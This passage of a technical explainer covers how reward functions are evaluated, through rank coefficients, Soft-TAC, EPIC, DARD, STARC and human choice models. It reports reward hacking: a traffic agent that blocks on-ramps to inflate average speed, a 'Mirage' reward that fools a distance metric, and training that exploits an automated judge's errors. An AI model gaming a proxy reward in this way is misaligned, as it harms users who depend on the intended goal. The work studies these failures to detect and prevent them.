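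Twelve trajectories is also a small sample. Muslimani and colleagues calculated coefficients for 54 rewards from small samples and from 1,200 trajectories, then measured how similarly the two sets of coefficients ranked the rewards, again with Kendall's tau. With 12 trajectories, the average tau was 0.83, which means that roughly one pair of rewards in twelve came out in the wrong order. With 25, the average was 0.93, and the results varied much less from sample to sample.

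### Tuning a reward for a lunar lander

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a real person's judgements and a harder task. Participants had to set eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft on a pad. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better clip in each. The participants reviewed 15 of these pairs.

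Of 11 new participants, five saw the totals that their weights gave to both clips in each pair, so they could check the order themselves. The other six saw the same totals and the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward and measured how often they landed on the pad:

| Saw the coefficient while tuning | Final coefficient | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
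| no | 0.24 | 0% |
| no | 0.41 | 0% |
| yes | 0.42 | 0% |
| no | 0.61 | 0% |
| yes | 0.62 | 100% |
| no | 0.64 | 99% |
| no | 0.68 | 0% |
| yes | 0.73 | 17% |
| yes | 0.75 | 60% |
| yes | 0.76 | 100% |
| yes | 0.81 | 99% |

The average success rate was 0.63 with the coefficient and 0.20 without it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were very small. Only one person in the group without the coefficient produced a reward that worked at all. A second such person would have doubled that group's average to about 0.40.

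Tau-b between the table's last two columns is 0.51, so rewards with higher coefficients tended to go with more landings, but there were exceptions. An agent whose reward had a coefficient of 0.68 never landed on the pad, while one whose reward had 0.62 always did.

The reward with a coefficient of 0.73 gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It agreed with most of the researcher's preferences, but agents learn slowly from a reward they rarely receive, and this one didn't include the distance to the pad. The coefficient compares preferences and doesn't measure how easy a reward is to learn from.

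### Training a reward on the score

Participants given the coefficient still changed their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 for those without it, so Muslimani and colleagues looked for a way for a computer to maximise the coefficient directly. This is difficult because the coefficient is a count. A small change to a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the score doesn't change and can't be used to tell which way to adjust the weight.

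Their replacement, Soft-TAC, uses the size of each difference. Let G₁ and G₂ be the totals for the two trajectories in a pair, and let y be 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second. Soft-TAC is the average over all pairs of

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. With α = 1, a pair in the right order scores 0.76 if the totals differ by 1 and 0.995 if they differ by 3. As α grows, the score approaches 1 for every pair in the right order and −1 for every pair in the wrong order, so the average approaches the coefficient itself.

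In that limit, Muslimani and colleagues prove two guarantees, both assuming that the reward model can express some reward that gets every true preference right. One is that if the data contain no errors, the rewards with the best Soft-TAC score are exactly the ones that order every pair as the person did.

The second guarantee covers errors. Suppose the person's answer is wrong with probability η, which may be higher for difficult pairs than for easy ones. A correctly ordered pair then contributes (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η on average, and a wrongly ordered one contributes the negative of that. With an error rate of 30%, the contributions are 0.4 and −0.4. As long as η is below one half for every pair, the correct order of each pair scores better on average, so the errors don't change which reward is best. This holds for averages over unlimited data, and a small data set can still be misleading.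 The experiments also used α = 1, so the proofs don't apply to them exactly.

The standard alternative is the cross-entropy loss, which treats each preference as a noisy choice whose odds depend on the difference in totals. Its gradient stays large on pairs that the model gets badly wrong, while Soft-TAC's nearly vanishes. In a toy example with four correct labels and one wrong one, the wrong label's gradient under cross-entropy was about 1.5, roughly enough to cancel the four correct labels, which contributed 0.3 to 0.4 each. Under Soft-TAC, the wrong label's gradient was almost zero. A small gradient helps if the label is a mistake, but it can hurt if the person was right and the model is confidently wrong.

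Muslimani and colleagues compared the two methods on Lunar Lander and two simulated robots, using human preferences:

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reacher, final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |

Soft-TAC has a better average than cross-entropy in every row, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Both methods fall well short of agents trained on the task's own reward.

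The results in Gran Turismo 7 were clearer. For fast driving, the researchers learned the weight for progress along the track and kept the others fixed. Soft-TAC learned a weight of 7.0 and cross-entropy 0.5, compared with a default of 1.0. The average best lap took 271 seconds with Soft-TAC, 278 with cross-entropy and 276 with the default reward, making Soft-TAC significantly faster than both. The labels came from lap times, though, so this experiment tested how well the method recovers a known preference for speed.

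People ranked races by driving style, from aggressive to timid. Agents trained with Soft-TAC to be aggressive collided and left the track more often than agents with the default reward, but didn't finish significantly higher. Those trained to be timid had fewer collisions and finished lower.

### Swaps that cost different amounts

The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, regardless of how much value the user could lose. In the example where A, B and C have values of 10, 8 and 0, Agents One and Two each reverse one pair out of three, so both score (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. But the user can lose 8 in value from Agent One's mistake and only 2 from Agent Two's.

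With more actions, the worse agent can get the higher score. Suppose there are ten actions, and the user values the best at 100 and the rest at close to 0. One agent swaps the top two but ranks the rest correctly. It agrees with the user on 44 of 45 pairs and scores 0.96, but the user loses about 100 in value every time it chooses among all ten. Another agent puts the best action first and the other nine in reverse order. It scores −0.6, but the user loses nothing as long as the best action is available. Accuracy figures for language reward models have the same weakness when they count correctly ordered pairs.

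If the user's values are known, one remedy is to weight each pair of actions by the difference in their values. In the three-action example, the weights are 2, 10 and 8, so Agent One scores (12 − 8)/20 = 0.2 and Agent Two scores (18 − 2)/20 = 0.8. But if A is always available, Agent One is better, because its one ranking error never affects its choice. A weighted score therefore still has to account for which choices the agent will face.

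### Pooling cases from different situations

Suppose the user values two actions at 100 and 99 in one situation and two others at 1 and 0 in a second situation. The agent values the first pair at 99 and 100 and the second pair at 0 and 1, so it makes the wrong choice both times. Yet the linear correlation between the user's values and the agent's across all four actions is 0.9998.

Almost all of the variation in the list comes from the gap between the two situations, and the user and the agent agree on that gap. The agent never chooses between situations here, and potential shaping could change the gap without affecting any choice. Subtracting each situation's average before computing the correlation leaves the user with 0.5 and −0.5 in both situations and the agent with −0.5 and 0.5, so the correlation becomes −1. The user loses 1 per choice, which is the most they could lose in either situation,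 even though it looks small beside 100.

Kendall's tau is less misleading with four cases. Four pairs agree and two disagree, so the pooled score is 0.33. But it becomes misleading in the same way when there are more situations. If there are 100 situations with widely separated values and two actions in each, 19,800 pairs compare actions from different situations and only 100 compare actions from the same one. An agent that ranks all 100 same-situation pairs wrongly and every other pair correctly scores 0.99. Calculating tau within each situation gives −1 in every situation. For trajectories, the rule that both members of a pair share a starting distribution prevents this pooling.

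### What to report with a score

A coefficient of 0.8 means little without some details about how someone obtained it. A useful report would include:

- The formula and its inputs: tau-a or tau-b, the number of ties, the discount factor, and whether the comparison uses totals or averages.
- Who or what ranked the cases. A person, a task metric and another AI model are very different sources.
- How the researchers chose the cases, and whether each comparison stays within one situation or starting distribution. If there are many situations, the worst scores belong beside the average.
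- The number of comparisons and the uncertainty. If an agent agrees on three quarters of 15 independent pairs, its score of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.22. With 148 pairs, it is about 0.07. Pairs taken from a single ranking overlap, so they give less information than the same number of independent ones.
- The disagreements themselves, with the user's loss from each and how often the choice is likely to come up.

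Some participants in the Hungry-Thirsty study asked for something similar. Two liked the coefficient-only condition least because a single number left out too much, and one who had the plot valued seeing exactly which trajectories were out of order. The report could show that Agent One agrees with the user on two of three pairs, scores 0.33, and loses 8 whenever it has to choose between B and C.

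## Distances between reward functions and what they guarantee

A rank correlation is based on comparisons the user has made. In a benchmark or simulator, the tester may have the user's whole reward function, and can then calculate the distance between it and the agent's reward function without training an agent or asking the user anything else. A small distance can guarantee small regret, but the guarantee depends heavily on which cases the tester compares.

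### Subtracting one reward from another

Euclidean distance is a poor measure of whether two reward functions lead to the same choices. It is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the rewards for each state–action pair. The machine owner's rewards are 1 for keeping a good machine, 0.2 for keeping a worn one and −0.5 for replacing either. An agent with rewards ten times as large makes the same choices as the owner, but its distance from the owner is 11.2. The agent that never replaces a worn machine, because its reward for replacing is −1.2, is only 0.99 away.

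Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that very different rewards can also be very close. If we divide the owner's rewards by 100, they are only 0.025 away from their own negatives, although the two rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. A useful distance has to ignore harmless differences in scaling and potential shaping.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first distance of this kind, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It compares rewards for transitions, each consisting of a situation s, an action a and the next situation s′.

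The first step is to remove any shaping by replacing each reward function with a standard version:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)].

The capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn independently at random. The three added terms therefore use the average reward for leaving s′, the average reward for leaving s, and the overall average reward.

To see why this removes shaping, let m be the average potential. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward itself. It adds γm − Φ(s′) to the average for leaving s′, γm − Φ(s) to the average for leaving s, and γm − m to the overall average. The total change is

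γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[γm − Φ(s′)] − [γm − Φ(s)] − γ[γm − m] = 0.

For example, the owner gets a reward of 1 for keeping a good machine that stays good. If all situations and actions are equally likely, the standard version of this reward is 0.93. Giving the good machine a potential of 2 lowers the reward to 0.8, but the standard version is still 0.93.

In the second step, the tester calculates the Pearson correlation, ρ, between the two standard versions over transitions drawn from a coverage distribution. Multiplying either reward function by a positive constant doesn't change ρ, so the units of the rewards no longer matter.

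The last step converts the correlation to a distance:

D = √[(1 − ρ)/2].

This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The three-action example needs only the correlation step, because with a single choice there are no later situations and no shaping to remove. The user's values of 10, 8 and 0 have a mean of 6, so they differ from it by 4, 2 and −6. The differences are 4, −6 and 2 for Agent One, and 2, 4 and −6 for Agent Two. Multiplying each agent's differences by the user's and adding the products gives −8 for Agent One and 52 for Agent Two. The squared differences sum to 56 for the user and for each agent, so dividing by 56 gives correlations of −0.14 and 0.93. The corresponding distances are 0.76 and 0.19.

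Unlike Kendall's tau, which gave both agents 0.33, this distance reflects how much the user minds each swap. But correlation also depends on the sizes of the agent's own values, which may not matter. If Agent One's values were 100, 0 and 1, it would make the same choices between outcomes that are certain, but its distance from the user would fall to 0.42. The more distant agent is also still the better one if A is always available.

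On the three-by-three grid, EPIC gives the desired results. It assigns a distance of 0 to Sparse and Dense, which differ only by scaling and shaping, and 0.27 to Path and Cliff, which have the same best policy unless the grid is slippery.

EPIC is also quick to compute. Gleave and colleagues tried a more direct method, which searches for the shaping and scaling that bring two rewards closest together. On a simple task, this method took 31 hours and gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards. EPIC took less than two hours and gave a distance below 0.001, and a rougher EPIC estimate took 17 seconds.

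### What EPIC guarantees

Suppose the agent follows the best policy for its own reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that the user's regret is at most

16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

- D is the EPIC distance between the two rewards.
- ‖R‖₂ is the size of the user's reward function, the square root of the sum of its squared rewards. If the user doubles every reward, the regret doubles too.
- 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for the machine, allows for a loss that the agent repeats at every step.
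- K measures how well the tester's cases cover what the two best policies do. No transition may be more than K times as likely under either policy, at any time step, as it is in the coverage distribution. If a policy has a 20% chance of making a transition that is only 0.1% of the tester's cases, K is at least 200.

The 16 is a constant from the proof. If every transition is covered equally, K is at most the number of situations squared times the number of actions. This limit is 8 for the machine and 40,000 for a ten-by-ten grid with four actions.

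The EPIC distance between the owner's reward function and that of the agent that never replaces anything is 0.08, if all eight conceivable transitions are equally likely. With K = 8 and ‖R‖₂ = 1.75, the bound on the owner's regret is about 185. The actual regret, starting with a worn machine, is 2.31, and even the worst policy would have a regret of only 9.3. The bound would guarantee a regret below 1 only if the distance were less than 0.0005.

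The formula is therefore more useful for showing what happens as the distance approaches zero than for bounding a particular agent's regret. If K stays bounded, regret also approaches zero, even in environments the tester has never seen.

A large distance between two reward functions does not guarantee high regret. If the agent's actions don't affect what happens, every policy does equally well, so regret is zero however far apart the rewards are.

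Gleave and colleagues tested the distance in a simulated maze where an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They used four methods to learn rewards from artificial data, trained new agents on each learned reward, and scored the agents by the true reward. They then repeated the training with the wall in a different place.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Score in the original maze | Score with the wall moved |
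|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using situations only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using situations and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distance clearly separates the two useful rewards from the two bad ones, but it doesn't predict which useful reward does better after the wall moves.

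The method that learns from demonstrations trains an agent alongside each reward it learns. Two of these agents scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. But new agents trained from scratch on the same two rewards failed, so someone who watched only the original agents would have approved two bad rewards.

### Transitions that cannot happen or that nobody sampled

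A worn machine can't become good if the owner keeps it, and a replaced machine can't be worn the next period, so three of the eight conceivable transitions are impossible. EPIC's averages include all eight by design, because a transition that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. Including impossible transitions, such as a household robot teleporting across a room, causes trouble when the reward is a neural network that wasn't trained on anything like them.

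Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), which replaces the random next situations in EPIC's averages with ones that a model of the environment predicts. In a simulated task of dodging bouncing balls, agents trained on a reward learned from labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.69, almost as large as between unrelated rewards, while the DARD distance was 0.028. With a simulated robot arm, EPIC put a reward learned from preferences closer to the true reward than one learned from labels, although agents trained on the first scored 33 and agents trained on the second scored 82. DARD put the two rewards in the right order. But DARD needs an accurate model of an environment that won't change much, and it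 is sensitive to noise when all nearby transitions have similar rewards, as they often do in robotics.

Missing data causes a similar problem. On a ten-by-ten grid there are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that missing transitions distort the usual estimate of EPIC. In the paper's example, the standard version of the reward should be 0 whatever the shaping. It was always 0 when the sample included every transition, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of them missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. The errors arise because the estimate divides each sum by the number of transitions in a complete sample instead of the number actually sampled.

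The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) is an alternative to EPIC and DARD that adds terms to cancel more of the shaping when data are missing. Under assumptions about which transitions are missing, the bound on its worst-case shaping error is one third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. The three distances were also tested on identifying which agent had produced a set of behaviour, using the reward inferred from that behaviour. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24. With StarCraft II's own game score as the reward, SRRD identified 76.5% of cases correctly, compared with 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD.

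### STARC compares advantages

Skalse and colleagues define a whole family of distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics. Every member has the same three steps:

1. Standardise each reward function so that potential shaping and redistribution make no difference.
2. Normalise it by dividing it by its overall size, so that scaling makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

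EPIC removes shaping but not redistribution, the harmless change that moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average.

One way to standardise a reward is to pick any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and calculate its value V(s) in every situation. The standard version, which Skalse and colleagues call value-adjusted levelling, is

E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

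where S′ is the situation that actually follows the action. The expected value of R(s,a,S′) + γV(S′) is the long-run value Q(s,a), so the whole expression is Q(s,a) − V(s). This is the action's advantage under the fixed policy, so this version of STARC compares situation-action pairs directly.

We can use it on two agents that serve the machine's owner badly in different ways. The fixed policy is the owner's best one, which keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one. Those two actions have an advantage of 0 for the owner and both agents, so only replacing a good machine and keeping a worn one matter. The table shows half the ordinary distance between the normalised advantages, so that values run from 0 to 1.

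| | Advantage of replacing a good machine | Advantage of keeping a worn machine | STARC distance from the owner | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | −1.03 | −0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent that never replaces | −1.52 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Agent with the maintenance contract | −0.2 | −1 | 0.55 | 96% |

Worst-case regret here is the most the user can lose by switching from one policy to another that the agent ranks at least as high. The loss is measured as a share of the gap between the user's best and worst policies. The last column gives the worst-case regret when the machine starts out good.

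The agent with the contract is much further from the owner, although its best policy is the same as the owner's. The agent with the contract would be the better choice if both agents could follow their best policies, but STARC ranks it lower because STARC allows for agents that end up with any policy. A tester who is confident that an agent will find its best policy may care more about the smaller set of comparisons that affect that policy.

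Separating situations in this way also helps when learning a reward from data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares learning each reward directly with learning the differences in reward between actions in the same situation. Learning differences cancels out any effect that raises the scores of all actions in a situation equally, such as a rater's generosity. When the list of candidate reward functions is finite, this removes a source of error from the paper's guarantee. When rewards are weighted sums of features, neither method is always better, because differences can be harder to estimate than the rewards themselves.

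### Bounds in both directions

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every STARC metric, there are positive constants L and U such that

L × distance ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × distance.

The constants depend on the environment but not on the two rewards. Worst-case regret is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. In the table, worst-case regret is 1.6 times the distance for one agent and 1.75 times for the other.

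The reason is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function defines a direction in which return increases. If two rewards have almost the same direction, a change of policy that raises return under one can lower it only slightly under the other. The possible loss grows with the angle between the directions. Every STARC metric measures this angle, up to constant factors. Any other distance that gives both upper and lower bounds on the loss must also agree with STARC up to constant factors, although it may rank particular pairs of rewards differently.

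Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound on regret scales with the size of the user's reward function rather than with how much the user could gain or lose. Adding 1,000 to each of the owner's rewards changes no choice and leaves the EPIC distance the same, but makes the bound about 1,600 times as large.

Redistribution causes a more serious problem. Suppose the owner has a side bet that pays 100 when a machine they keep stays good and loses 100 when it wears out. The bet averages zero, so it doesn't affect any decision. An agent has the same bet, but all its other rewards are the negatives of the owner's, so it ranks every pair of policies backwards. The EPIC distance between them is only 0.012 because the bet dominates the correlation, while the STARC distance is 1, the maximum. EPIC's bound still holds, but the bet makes ‖R‖₂ so large that the bound guarantees nothing useful.

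EPIC can also give a large distance when there is no regret. An agent that gets a reward of 2 when a machine stays good and 0 when it wears out ranks every policy as the owner does. The STARC distance between their reward functions is 0, but the EPIC distance is 0.31.

In that case the larger number may be a useful warning, since this agent stops replacing worn machines after the move to the rougher factory. A STARC distance applies to one environment, so a tester has to recalculate it for the factory where the agent will work. EPIC's formula doesn't use the environment's probabilities, so its guarantee can extend to new environments.

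### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The environments were random, with 32 situations and four actions each, and regret in this experiment meant the loss from following the other reward's best policy. The correlations between distance and regret were:

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
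| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with value-adjusted levelling | 0.856 |
| The same, with absolute instead of squared differences | 0.873 |

STARC's advantage is consistent but not enormous. In 40 of 42 comparisons that used the same normalising and measuring methods, value-adjusted levelling did better than EPIC's way of standardising rewards. The choice of those methods can matter much more, since with one combination the correlation for EPIC's standard version fell from 0.778 to 0.052.

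These environments are small enough to calculate every value exactly, but in larger ones the tester has to estimate the values from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this with Reacher, a simulated robot arm that moves towards a target. The version of the distance they used runs from 0 to 2.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
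| Reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the expected order, but the first should be 0 and the last 2. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the first is too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That doesn't explain why the last is too low. Noise also makes any two rewards look less related, whether they agree or disagree, which would pull both estimates towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. Whatever the cause, a tester can't tell from an estimate of 0.9 alone whether a reward is equivalent to the user's or seriously wrong.

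Estimating V also takes computation. Nyanhongo and colleagues argue that it can take about as much as learning a policy, the step these distances were supposed to avoid. Fixing the policy makes estimation somewhat easier, since the program only has to evaluate that policy, not improve it.

### A reward that is wrong in one place

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to defeat their own method. It equals the true reward in the maze except near one spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. That spot is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall, and off the best route to the goal.

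They measured its distance from the true reward using transitions from an agent that moved at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. The reward learned from labels is shown for comparison:

| Source of transitions | Mirage | Learned from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Expert | 0.00005 | 0.034 |
| Mixture | 0.397 | 0.026 |

When distances are estimated from the expert's transitions, Mirage looks as close to the true reward as the true reward does to itself. But agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.19 for those trained on the true reward and −5.47 for those trained on the learned one. Two of the three tests would have led a tester to choose the wrong reward.

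EPIC's bound accounts for this. An agent trained on Mirage heads for a place that hardly appears in the tester's data, so K is very large and a small distance no longer guarantees a small regret. But K depends on where the agent will go, and the tester hoped to avoid training an agent to find out.

The mixture works because the expert's moves get the agent around the wall and the random moves then take it off the usual path. A tester won't always know which mixture will reach the important places, but can at least check whether the distance depends on the source of the data. The distance varied by a factor of almost 8,000 for Mirage, compared with less than two for each of the four learned rewards.

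### Small average error and large regret

Mirage shows that an agent in training looks for high rewards rather than sampling its reward at random. Some of the highest rewards may be mistakes, so the average error over a fixed set of cases is a poor guide to what will happen after training.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case. Suppose a language model gives a good answer 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives one of 1,000 bad answers. The user values a good answer at 0 and a bad one at −1. An automated judge, which replaces the user because it is cheaper, scores good answers 0 and bad ones 1. It is wrong about only one in a thousand of the model's answers, so its mean squared error is 0.004.

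Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This is the exact solution for maximising the judge's score minus a penalty for departing from the original model, where a higher β means a weaker penalty. Raising β from 5 to 10 increases the share of bad answers from 13% to 96%, because it amplifies the effect of the judge's mistakes even though the judge's scores stay the same.

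Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that separates the two causes. Regret, including the penalty, is at most

(β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the judge's error.

The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an answer's probability after training and its probability in the tester's sample, allowing for training on any blend of the judge's scores and the user's. If the sample comes from the original model, the factor is about 957 at β = 10. An error that looked negligible on average can therefore cause large regret.

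Labeling more of the original model's answers is an inefficient remedy, because most of those answers are good. In this example, if the user corrects the judge only on the answers they label, then even after 1.8 million labels there is a 95% chance that at least 21% of the trained model's answers will be bad.

Testers need far fewer labels if they focus on answers that training might make common. This method, called envelope sampling, weights each answer by the highest probability it could have after training on any reward within a certain distance of the judge's. Labeling about 20,000 answers drawn this way gives a 95% chance of finding all 1,000 bad answers. The calculation requires strong enough training and a limit on how wrong the judge can be, and Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that testers usually can't verify such a limit. In their experiments on writing clinical notes and on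 sycophancy, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced the exploitation of its errors, while correcting it with samples from the original model did not.

*Correlated Proxies* reports the same pattern in five simulated tasks. In each one, the agent's reward was correlated with the true reward under a reasonable base policy. The table gives the true reward for the base policy, for an agent trained only on its own reward, and for one trained with a penalty for visiting different situation-action pairs from the base policy:

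| Task | Base policy | Own reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control, thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring, thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In the traffic task, the agent was rewarded for higher average speed, while the true reward was for shorter journeys. When cars drive as humans do, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher. The trained agent learned to raise the average by blocking the on-ramps with its cars, so that traffic on the highway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited.

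The penalty is based on another bound. Let r be the correlation between the agent's reward and the true reward under the base policy, and let χ² measure how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. If the new policy raises the agent's reward by more than √[(1 − r²)χ²] standard deviations, it must raise the true reward too.

Suppose the correlation r is 0.99. If the new policy spends all its time on pairs that make up half of the base policy's visits, χ² is 1, and the rise must exceed 0.14 standard deviations. If those pairs make up only 0.1% of the base policy's visits, χ² is 999 and the rise must exceed 4.5 standard deviations, so even a correlation this high gives little protection when the new policy favors pairs the base policy rarely visits.

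Developers of language models face this problem when they judge a reward model, a program that scores answers, by how often it picks the better of two answers in a fixed test set. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models generally lead to better policies, but that regret can vary considerably between reward models of similar accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to a possible reason: during training, the reward model scores only the policy's own answers, which may be quite unlike those in the test set.

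The mismatch also grows as the policy changes. The method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy trains, giving more weight to examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. This significantly improved results on text summarisation and chatbot alignment. But reweighting can't help with kinds of answers that are missing from the data.

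### When the user's reward is only an estimate

All these distances compare two reward functions, one of which must be the user's. Researchers can supply it in a simulator. For example, *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) used EPIC to compare rewards from models that interpret images and text with the true rewards of simulated tasks. Fine-tuning substantially reduced the distance in every task. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distance metrics when a data set includes the true rewards.

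Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, since methods that reach similar results are more likely to be right. The methods could still all share a mistake, especially if they learned from the same data.

The other option is to estimate the user's reward once, with some effort, and compare agents with the estimate. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so an agent's distance from the user is at most its distance from the estimate plus the estimate's distance from the user. If an agent is 0.03 from an estimate that is within 0.05 of the owner's reward, the agent is at most 0.08 from the owner, which is the distance of the agent that never replaces a worn machine.

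## Finding out what the user's utility is

An estimate of the user's reward has to come from something the user says or does, such as choosing between two video clips, ranking trajectories or demonstrating a task. To turn choices into numbers, a program needs an assumption about how people choose. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be wrong too, no matter how much data the program has.

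### From choices to numbers

Most programs that learn rewards from choices use the Bradley-Terry model, which Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, calls the logit choice model. If two clips have total rewards G₁ and G₂, a person picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)).

If two clips have equal totals, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one clip's total is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 99.3% for a difference of 5.

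A learning program can infer utilities from a user's choices. Under a logistic choice model, if the user picks A over B in 73% of trials and B over C in 88%, then A's utility is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 2 higher than C's. The user should then pick A over C in 95% of trials. If the real figure is 80%, the model doesn't fit this user. In practice, the same question is rarely repeated often enough to measure a percentage, so programs adjust the reward to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the cross-entropy method, which Soft-TAC is an alternative to.

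If a person chooses between outcomes without error, their choices show only how they rank the outcomes, so the sizes of the differences can be inferred only from their inconsistency. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that has an even chance of winning something or losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the win is worth more than 10, but choices between the outcomes can show this only through the person's mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person wrongly picks the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 answers if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Asking them directly whether they would take the risk requires far fewer answers.

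The usual version of the model also assumes that people judge each clip only by the sum of its rewards. Suppose every step before a goal has a reward of −1. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both total −2, so the model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, but most people would presumably prefer the one that gets closer to the goal.

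### Judging the decisions

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before it hits, and another shows the car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The second clip has the lower total reward because of the scrape, even though it shows better driving.

Their model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each clip's total reward with the sum of its advantages, measured against the best policy. A best action has an advantage of 0, and any worse action has a negative advantage. The clip's regret is the negative of this sum.

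The two models can predict opposite choices. For the owner of a worn machine, keeping it brings an immediate reward of 0.2 and replacing it brings a reward of −0.5. If the owner compares one-period clips by total reward, they pick the clip that keeps the machine with probability 67%. But keeping it has an advantage of −0.23 and replacing it has an advantage of 0, so an owner who judges the decisions by their advantage picks the replacement with probability 56%.

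To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and pays $1 or $2 for most steps, depending on the road surface. The instructions stated these amounts, so the researchers knew the utility that participants were supposed to have. After excluding people who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

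The regret model had a cross-entropy loss of 0.57, which means it typically gave the choice people made a probability of about 57%. The loss was 0.62 for the summed-reward model (about 54%) and 0.69 for guessing (about 50%). The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

The difference mattered more when the researchers learned rewards from small samples of these choices. With roughly 18 to 90 choices, the regret model more often produced a reward whose best policy was nearly ideal. With 180 or more, both models always did so. The researchers collected part of the data specifically to improve the summed-reward model's results, and without that part it did worse than moving at random.

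Knox and colleagues also prove that an unlimited number of choices made by regret determine the best actions in every situation, even if the choices contain errors. This is because the clips with zero regret rank highest, and they contain only best actions. Agreement on the best actions is the weakest of the four grades of agreement. Learning them this way also requires a person who can recognise good decisions, which is demanding when the user wants an agent because they don't know what to do.

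The regret model also assumes that people ignore luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a poor decision with a good result. A person comparing clips might likewise judge the decision or the result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do both, and that training or the design of the questions can influence which they do. A tester who wants one kind of judgement should ask for it explicitly.

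### An advantage mistaken for a reward

If people judge decisions but the program is designed as if they add up rewards, the program learns advantages and uses them as rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) work out the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

Exact advantages do no harm, since using them as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged.

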